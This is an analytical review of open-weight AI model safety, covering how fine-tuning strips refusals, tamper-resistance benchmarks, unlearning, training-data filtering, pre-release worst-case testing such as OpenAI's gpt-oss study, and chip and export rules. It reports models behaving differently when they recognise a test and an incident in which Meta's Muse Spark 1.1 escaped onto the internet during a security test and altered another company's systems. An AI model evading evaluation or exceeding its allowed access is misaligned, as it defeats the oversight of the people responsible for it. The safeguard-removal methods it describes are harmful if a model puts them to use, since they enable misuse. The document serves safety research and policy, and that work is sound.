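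A small amount of further training is enough to restore the answers a model was trained to refuse, even if the training material doesn't cover the dangerous subject. Researchers infer from this that refusal training doesn't erase the knowledge, since otherwise someone would have to teach it to the model again. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

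Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its medical notes. Training adjusts the weights to fit those notes, and nothing in the notes reinforces the model's refusals. The resulting assistant may answer requests the original model would have declined, and the hospital won't notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

### How researchers measure durability

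Researchers often express durability as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same limit for unlearning methods. The counts of examples and steps are hard to compare because one step can use many examples.

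Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to standardise the measurement. They tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of a model and an attack, their software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. A model's result is then

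worst-case score = highest harmfulness across all attacks and settings, with capability loss of at most 10 percent.

The limit on capability loss matters because careless tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but reasons too poorly to be much use to a criminal. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59 percent. Measuring the worst case suits open weights, because an attacker can try many settings in private and keep whichever works best.

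All 21 models scored above 0.74, including those with added defences. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.86 and 0.93 in a smaller set of tests, so size alone doesn't seem to help. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but less than deliberate tampering did. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals, so their results don't show how well a model resists tampering if it never had the dangerous knowledge.

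### Training for tamper resistance

To strengthen refusals, a developer can simulate someone fine-tuning the model for harm during training, then adjust the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. The hope is that this will slow real attacks too.

So far, safeguards meant to survive publication have either weakened the model too much or protected it too little. A method called TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it cut the model's score on a test of general ability from about 45 to 18 percent. About eight points of that loss came from the model ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other methods left Llama models scoring 7 to 9 percent on the general test, roughly what guessing would score, and malicious tampering still brought their average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

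None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood the full-strength attack, but some did better against a deliberately weakened one. After the researchers tuned one defence for the weakened attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worthwhile against limited attempts, but it offers little against someone who can train for longer.

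### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer collects text on the subject the model should forget and other text on subjects it should retain. The developer then trains the model further so that its predictions get worse on the first collection but stay steady on the second.

A model can fail to predict forbidden text and still have the knowledge behind it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about such text. The method seemed to work until they fine-tuned the model on a small sample from the same subject, which reversed most of the effect. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning has obscured hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They note that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading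 methods.

Doing better is hard because a model doesn't store virology in one place. The same weights help with many subjects, so an edit deep enough to destroy knowledge of one subject is likely to damage knowledge of others. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims for the even harder goal of stopping a published model from learning a forbidden ability from new data while it still works normally otherwise.

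### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer can keep knowledge out of a model's training text instead of trying to remove it from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, tested this with biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without a filter on the training text.

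The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then screens the rest and discards any it classifies as hazardous. This second stage used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards everything the blocklist flags, which came to about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training.

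O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions on fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent. In the harder of their two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. In this test, the filter also prevented accidental loss of the safeguard, because fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight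 Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resistance measured in such tests can come from the numerical form of the weights instead of the missing knowledge. Filtering can therefore limit what a model knows at release and perhaps slow an attack, but it is not a guarantee against tampering.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and the strict filter removed much harmless science. A standard test might not detect the damage to the model's usefulness for specialised medical research.

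To go beyond filtering, the researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

### The price of restoring the knowledge

Filtering looks much weaker when the cost of undoing it is set beside the cost of training the model. For a model of a given size, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack used 305 million:

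550 billion ÷ 305 million ≈ 1,800.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and costs $50. They treat this as enough to recover the performance lost to filtering. At the same price and efficiency, training the model from scratch would cost about 1,800 times as much, or $90,000.

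Their own study, published in October 2026, covers protein language models. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, and their developers typically publish the weights. The usual safeguard is to filter the training data. Two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were already trained without large sets of viral data.

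Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only about 36 percent as much as the others at predicting the effects of viral mutations (plausible range 13 to 60 percent), so the gap widened with size. They improved 99 percent as much on other proteins.

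Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens. Even training on permitted, non-viral data recovered part of the ability to predict viral mutations, so a biologist could weaken this safeguard unintentionally.

| | Language model | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens in original training | 550 billion | 315 billion |
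| Estimated computing cost of training from scratch | $90,000 | $19,000 |
| Estimated computing cost of restoring the knowledge | $50 | $47 to $79 |

The $19,000 estimate uses the same rule of thumb as before, six operations per parameter for each token, and the hourly chip price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Their study is limited because they trained each model only once and measured how well it predicts proteins, not how much it would help someone make a dangerous virus.

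Recovery costs rose with model size, from about $15 at 650 million parameters to as much as $79 at 3 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues think they could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But they would have to rise enormously to become an obstacle for a frontier model. Kimi K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If it needed the same number of tokens to recover and the computing were equally efficient, recovery would cost about $750. If it needed 100 times as many tokens, the cost would be $75,000, still tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop.

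Getting the training data could be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This difficulty would hinder amateurs more than trained biologists, who would know what to look for. It is hardly an obstacle for the protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. Their models needed examples from a viral family to predict that family well, so withholding the data could work if other copies weren't already circulating.

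### Information supplied at the time of use

A model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject can still answer questions about it when given a relevant scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract came with the question.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But it did not survive tampering, and none of O'Brien and colleagues' defences worked when they combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts. Unlearning has the same weakness, since a prompt can restore the knowledge that the developer removed.

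O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This argument is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but weaker when an agent can search for papers by itself, compare dozens of them and explain the result to a beginner.

Filtering offers less protection if a model that knows little about a subject can still research it well online. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, because they know which terms to search for and which results to distrust. Casper and colleagues expect that something similar may be true of models, but know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, filtering would still make an open model less useful to a beginner, even with internet access.

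A closed service can use this weakness to its advantage by running a filtered model for everyone and giving approved researchers a library of sensitive papers for the model to consult. The developer of an open model can't control what people give the model to read.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Biology fits this description fairly well, because a model trained on novels, news and computer code is unlikely to work out how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory.

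General tendencies, such as abusiveness, are harder to filter out than specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which other researchers removed toxic text from the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can be abusive without specialised knowledge, and training on abusive text may help it recognise abuse and refuse to produce it.

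Hacking poses a different difficulty because the harmful and useful skills overlap. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program fails, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. A developer could delete every article on computer security from the training data, but a model that had read billions of lines of code might still recognise many flaws. It would also be less useful to the people who fix them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities.

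Filtering the base model's training documents also doesn't stop a developer from building up its hacking skill through practice in later training. GLM-5.3, for example, became much better at exploiting flaws than GLM-5.2 without a new base model.

Even in biology, filtering has to be broad. Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, and they cite one ineffective attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A broad filter also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers, who might then need a closed model.

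### Keeping risky knowledge in separable parts

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the software company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, propose a method called GRAM for teaching a model hazardous subjects in a way that lets them be removed cleanly. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Amodei called this line of research promising in Anthropic's July statement.

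Training proceeds differently depending on the text:

- **Ordinary text** always updates the core of the model. Now and then a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
- **Sensitive text**, such as virology papers, runs through both the core and the matching module. The module learns from every batch, while the core learns from only some of them.

Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. To publish the model, the developer deletes the sensitive modules and releases the rest. It can keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted users. This approach requires only one large training run, whereas filtering requires a separate run for every combination of subjects.

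Roland and colleagues measure what remains by comparing each model with an ordinary one that trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means nothing has been lost. In a small test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it had removed, while a filtered model scored 0.99 and 0.65. The ratios for removed topics stay well above zero because much of predicting any story relies on knowledge of general English.

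Roland and colleagues then trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM performed as well as filtering and took a fifth as much computation to train five versions of the model. When half of the training documents had no subject label, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average ratio for removed subjects of 0.60 against 0.85. This could be a great advantage in practice, because no filter recognises every hazardous document. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

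The method also worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more effective in larger models. But even the largest of these is far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In the cybersecurity test, the model became worse at predicting research papers on security. Defenders use those papers too, so the result doesn't show that GRAM can separate attack from defence.

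The tampering test was also much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the ability, as with filtering. The developer would also have to guard the deleted modules, because anyone who stole one could put it back into the published model.

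## How open release changes safety testing

Because people can remove a published model's safeguards, testing the model as released shows only part of what it can do. Before publication, the developer also has to find out what the model could do if an adversary modified it. Once the weights are public, everyone else can test the model too.

### What outside evaluators gain

Outsiders who test a closed model work under the company's rules, and the company can refuse them access or close an account that sends suspicious requests. An evaluator with a copy of the weights needs no permission, and the company can't change that copy halfway through the study.

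Open weights also let evaluators test a model separately from the filters around it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published on 10 August, two weeks after the weights, compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the company's filter was on, with the published weights on another host's servers, where there was no filter. Agarwal switched the model's reasoning on in one set-up and off in the other, so a difference between them could come from the reasoning as well as from the filter. Because the weights are public, anyone can check this by repeating the comparison with the same reasoning setting in both.

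When a closed model refuses a question, an outsider often can't tell whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it. An evaluator who has the weights can train away the refusal and ask again. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data that AISI researchers co-wrote, depended on this kind of access. Tse and colleagues add that evaluators can attack an open model with the same public tools that criminals would use.

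These advantages support the claim, made in the July letter from Nvidia and others, that openness helps people find flaws. But few developers publish their training data, so an evaluator usually can't check whether it included the test questions.

Outside findings also tend to arrive late. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, but by then Z.ai could not change the copies people had already downloaded. UK AISI and CAISI started testing Kimi K3 earlier, in the 11 days between its launch and the publication of its weights.

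### Testing what an adversary could build

Before publication, outsiders can test a model only if the developer lets them, so most of the responsibility for testing falls on the developer. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

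Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation but disappear when someone retrains the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

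*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for these risks. The researchers assumed an adversary with machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

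Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program or file to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

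### Results and the decision to publish

In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of the internal biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

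In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Scores on the professional puzzles rose so slightly that chance could explain the increase. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The altered model failed mostly because of ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, using its tools badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

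### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune rival open models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, so they underestimated what an adversary could get from them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little to what adversaries could already do with open models.

The comparison with o3 could err in the other direction. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most help an adversary could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards stopped most of those tricks, adversaries had less help available than the study assumed, and an open model of similar ability would have added more than the comparison suggests.

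The tests may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before training. Restoring them might have made little difference, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which had trained on more biology, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology tests.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. Someone attacking a live network would probably set off an alarm long before that, but someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws could fail hundreds of times without being detected.

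The finding that hacking practice adds little may be specific to gpt-oss, since further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at exploitation than GLM-5.2. The company writes on the *GLM-5.3* model page that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with similar resources could in principle have trained the published GLM-5.2 to the same level, and testing that model as released in June would not have revealed that potential.

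A developer can't test every possible alteration. Casper and colleagues point out that besides fine-tuning a model, people can prune parts of it, merge it with another model or compress its weights. Most research on tampering covers only fine-tuning. For fine-tuning alone, *TamperBench* tried 360 combinations of attack and setting on each of its small models, and repeating that with a model the size of Kimi K3 would be extremely expensive. The developer has to pick a few attacks based on who it expects to carry them out.

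### Describing the adversary before the test

In his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang proposes that developers describe that adversary in writing before they start testing. He compares this to medical trials, in which researchers register their analysis plan in advance so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. His profile has six attributes, which the table applies to the adversary in OpenAI's study and to an invented ransomware gang.

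| Attribute | OpenAI's assumed adversary | Invented ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Expert in machine learning | Can run published tools |
| Prior domain knowledge | Can collect specialist data | Knows extortion, but can't find new flaws |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated | Five people |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong training systems | Rented servers |
| Financial capacity | At least $1 million for computing | $20,000 |
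| Time horizon | Not stated | Six months |

The gang couldn't retrain gpt-oss as OpenAI did, but it could download a version that someone else had altered and spend six months trying it on neglected systems. A developer could measure that danger by giving ordinary hackers an altered model and plenty of time, and seeing what they achieved. OpenAI's study was designed to find the limit of the model's ability, so it gives little evidence of how many such gangs would succeed.

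A developer could still choose to test against a weak adversary to get a reassuring result. If it publishes the adversary profile it used, outsiders can at least see the choice and object to it. The profile is also only a forecast of who will misuse the model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai developed together, is meant to help a developer turn test results into a decision about release. It has four dimensions:

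- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model and under what controls. The same published file may end up in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's rented server.
- **Threat source** covers whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. This includes criminals, but also careless operators, badly connected systems and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** covers the skills that make the harm possible, especially any skill without which it couldn't happen. For an open model, the developer should measure these after a well-resourced adversary's alterations.
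- **Societal resilience** is society's ability to withstand the harm and recover, for example through prompt security updates or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threat sources and the model's capability. A model is too dangerous to publish when that risk exceeds society's resilience, meaning how much risk it can absorb. Both can change, so a model that crosses this threshold this year might be acceptable next year.

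Publishing a model makes its environment less controlled and adds threat sources, so Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open models. OpenAI's 2025 releases fit this reasoning, though they came before the framework. In July, the company launched ChatGPT Agent as a closed service and treated it as High in biology. When it published gpt-oss less than three weeks later, one of its two main questions about the model was whether an adversary could raise it to High.

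Publication can also increase resilience, because defenders get the model too. A developer who expects defenders to gain more will therefore set a higher threshold than one who expects attackers to gain more. The framework has no formula for weighing the dimensions. Tse and colleagues ask instead for a "holistic judgment" and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

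They leave out the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### An invented model in the yellow zone

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, which runs on a single eight-chip server. On a test of simulated cyberattacks, the finished model completes 10 percent of the tasks, because it refuses most of them. After the developer's testers remove the refusals, it completes 40 percent. After a month of hacking practice, it completes 55 percent.

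The developer rates a closed model yellow at a score of 50 percent and red at 80 percent. It lowers these thresholds to 35 and 70 percent for open models. If the developer kept Heron closed and its safeguards held, the relevant score would be 10 percent and the model would be green. To publish the weights, the developer has to use a score of 55 percent, which makes Heron yellow.

The developer also considers that, after an open release, nobody could monitor how people used the model. Any professional team could rent a server, remove the model's refusals and post the modified version for beginners. Most of the flaws that Heron exploits already have fixes, but clinics and water companies usually take four months to install them.

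The developer therefore holds back the weights for four months and gives vetted security teams access through an API. It then repeats the test with updated software on the target machines. If the altered Heron now completes 30 percent of the tasks, and most organisations have installed the updates, the developer can move Heron to green and publish the weights. If a second month of hacking practice has raised the score to 72 percent, Heron is red and the weights stay private.

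This outcome depends on how hard the developer tried. If it had tested only the finished model, it would have recorded 10 percent and published at once. A company that wants to release quickly therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing necessary and say auditors need full access to the weights. With that access, auditors could repeat the hacking practice and check whether the developer had stopped too early.

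### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as a practical example. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks. Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

Z.ai also tried to give defenders a head start by opening a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It rated more than 1,000 of them high or critical and offered to scan other open-source projects' code. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai.

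The value of the head start depends on how many of those flaws the projects' maintainers fixed before the weights came out. After that, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to search the same projects for flaws. The ledger lists an average of about nine flaws per project, and volunteers could need far longer than two weeks to fix them.

Two weeks is also a short time for testing. CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. If it had started on GLM-5.3 at the announcement and worked at the same pace, it would have finished eight days after the weights came out. Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, but these measure the model as Z.ai trained it, not after further training by an adversary.

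*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai released the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence and acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

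Under the framework, the risks of a yellow model are tolerable only while certain protections are in place, and publication removes many of them. The developer therefore needs a reason to think the model has become green before publishing it in full. Society can hardly have become much more resilient in two weeks, so the safety evaluation would have had to show that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than Z.ai had feared, or that its trained safeguards would last.

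### Longer intermediate stages

A developer with lasting doubts could keep a model partly closed for longer. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the developer publishes most of a model's layers and keeps the others on its own servers. The user's computer runs the published layers and sends the intermediate results to the developer's servers, which run the rest. The developer can then refuse to serve someone who abuses the model.

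But the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers can also reconstruct a small hidden part fairly easily, and nobody knows how much of a frontier model the developer would have to keep back to prevent this.

A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model would work only on requests the developer had encrypted too. Existing software for this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times that size.

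### What tests can miss

Even thorough testing is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, who warned the House of Commons in Ottawa of this in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer with the same uncertainty about an open model would have to resolve it before publishing the model.

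Safety testing is difficult partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model. Casper and colleagues note that a few well-chosen training examples, or more time to reason, can raise a model's performance well above what the developer advertised. Tse and colleagues want a developer to repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the training, the tools or the form of release. But nobody has to repeat them when an outsider builds better software around weights that are already public.

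A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Open weights partly remedy this by letting evaluators compare the model's internal activity during obvious tests with its activity during ordinary requests, suppress the difference and run the test again. This works only if they find the right internal pattern. Fine-tuning the model for a dangerous skill can also help, because rewarding strong performance makes it harder for the model to hide an ability.

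Published tests become less useful as their answers spread. When Wallace and colleagues gave their hacking model a browser, they had to block every site they could find that explained the puzzles. For biology, they asked experts to write up laboratory procedures that the experts had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online. This produced 52 usable procedures with three questions each. Keeping such questions private stops the answers from spreading, but outsiders then can't repeat the test. An adversary can also train a model on published questions about dangerous subjects, which is why Wallace and colleagues included several public test sets in their own training material.

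Some dangers are discovered only after a model is published. GLM-5.3's weights had been available for about two months when Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into exploits. Tse and colleagues say that parties other than the developer, such as the sites that host the model, have to respond to late discoveries. Those sites would also have to find any altered copies, and Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face already struggles to identify and remove models that break its rules. A more direct remedy for the Firefox exploits was for Mozilla to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

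## Which laws and rules can reach an open model

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how to test their open models and whether to publish them. A government that wants more say can act at five points: when a developer obtains chips and trains a model, when it decides to release the weights, when websites and cloud companies host them, when businesses use them, and when someone uses a copy to commit a crime. At each later point, officials have more people to deal with and are less likely to find them. They also have little direct power over a release decision made in another country.

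### Chips and training

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but had appeared free to rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, according to Just Security.

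Exporters now need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. By an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. The permitted chips would then deliver

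750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

At that rate, a training run of that size would take a little over two years. With 10,000 chips it would take two months.

The limit therefore makes it hard to train a large new base model on rented chips, but it still allows further training of an existing one. In a month, 750 chips could do about 4 percent of the computing for that large training run. Further training alone made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, though the amount of computing used is not public. Chinese developers can also use Huawei's chips, and the rule does not restrict weights that are already public.

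The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the authority for every part of the rule. According to National Law Review, the department also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which would surprise many of the companies involved.

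The rule was due to take effect on 19 November (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Congress could settle the question of authority. By 1 December, lawmakers were discussing whether the annual defence bill should include a permanent ban on remote access (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### The American review framework

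An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which American developers would let the government review frontier models before release. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework leaves out open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

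Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework explicitly says it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. That clause alone would not rule out a review before release, so the evidence for the wider exemption is what people told reporters. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

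The exemption may reflect a wish for more American open models, as Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a review lasting a few weeks, which most users would hardly notice.

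Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thinks the campaign against a ban on open models went too far when it won them an exemption from safety review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That version would be exempt from the review that applies to closed models, even though Meta could not recall the weights after publishing them.

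Reviewing an open model can still be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards, because developers can test the model with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy gives a different answer to people who call such reviews pointless, which is that users can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. That answer is weaker because they would do so on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop them.

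The exemption may also help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seems more worried about a closed oligopoly than about Chinese competition. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American review could hardly have covered Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was the wrong tool for them.

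Conner doubts that the framework is voluntary even for closed models. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts how OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. The administration approved a broad launch in July. If officials can get a launch limited informally, they could also ask an open developer to wait, whatever the framework covers. But they would have trouble forcing a developer to wait. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a basis in statute.

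### Export controls on weights

The order against Anthropic shows how an export control could stop an open release. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the order required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. If an American developer received such an order before publishing a model's weights, it could not post them online without a licence, because foreigners could download them.

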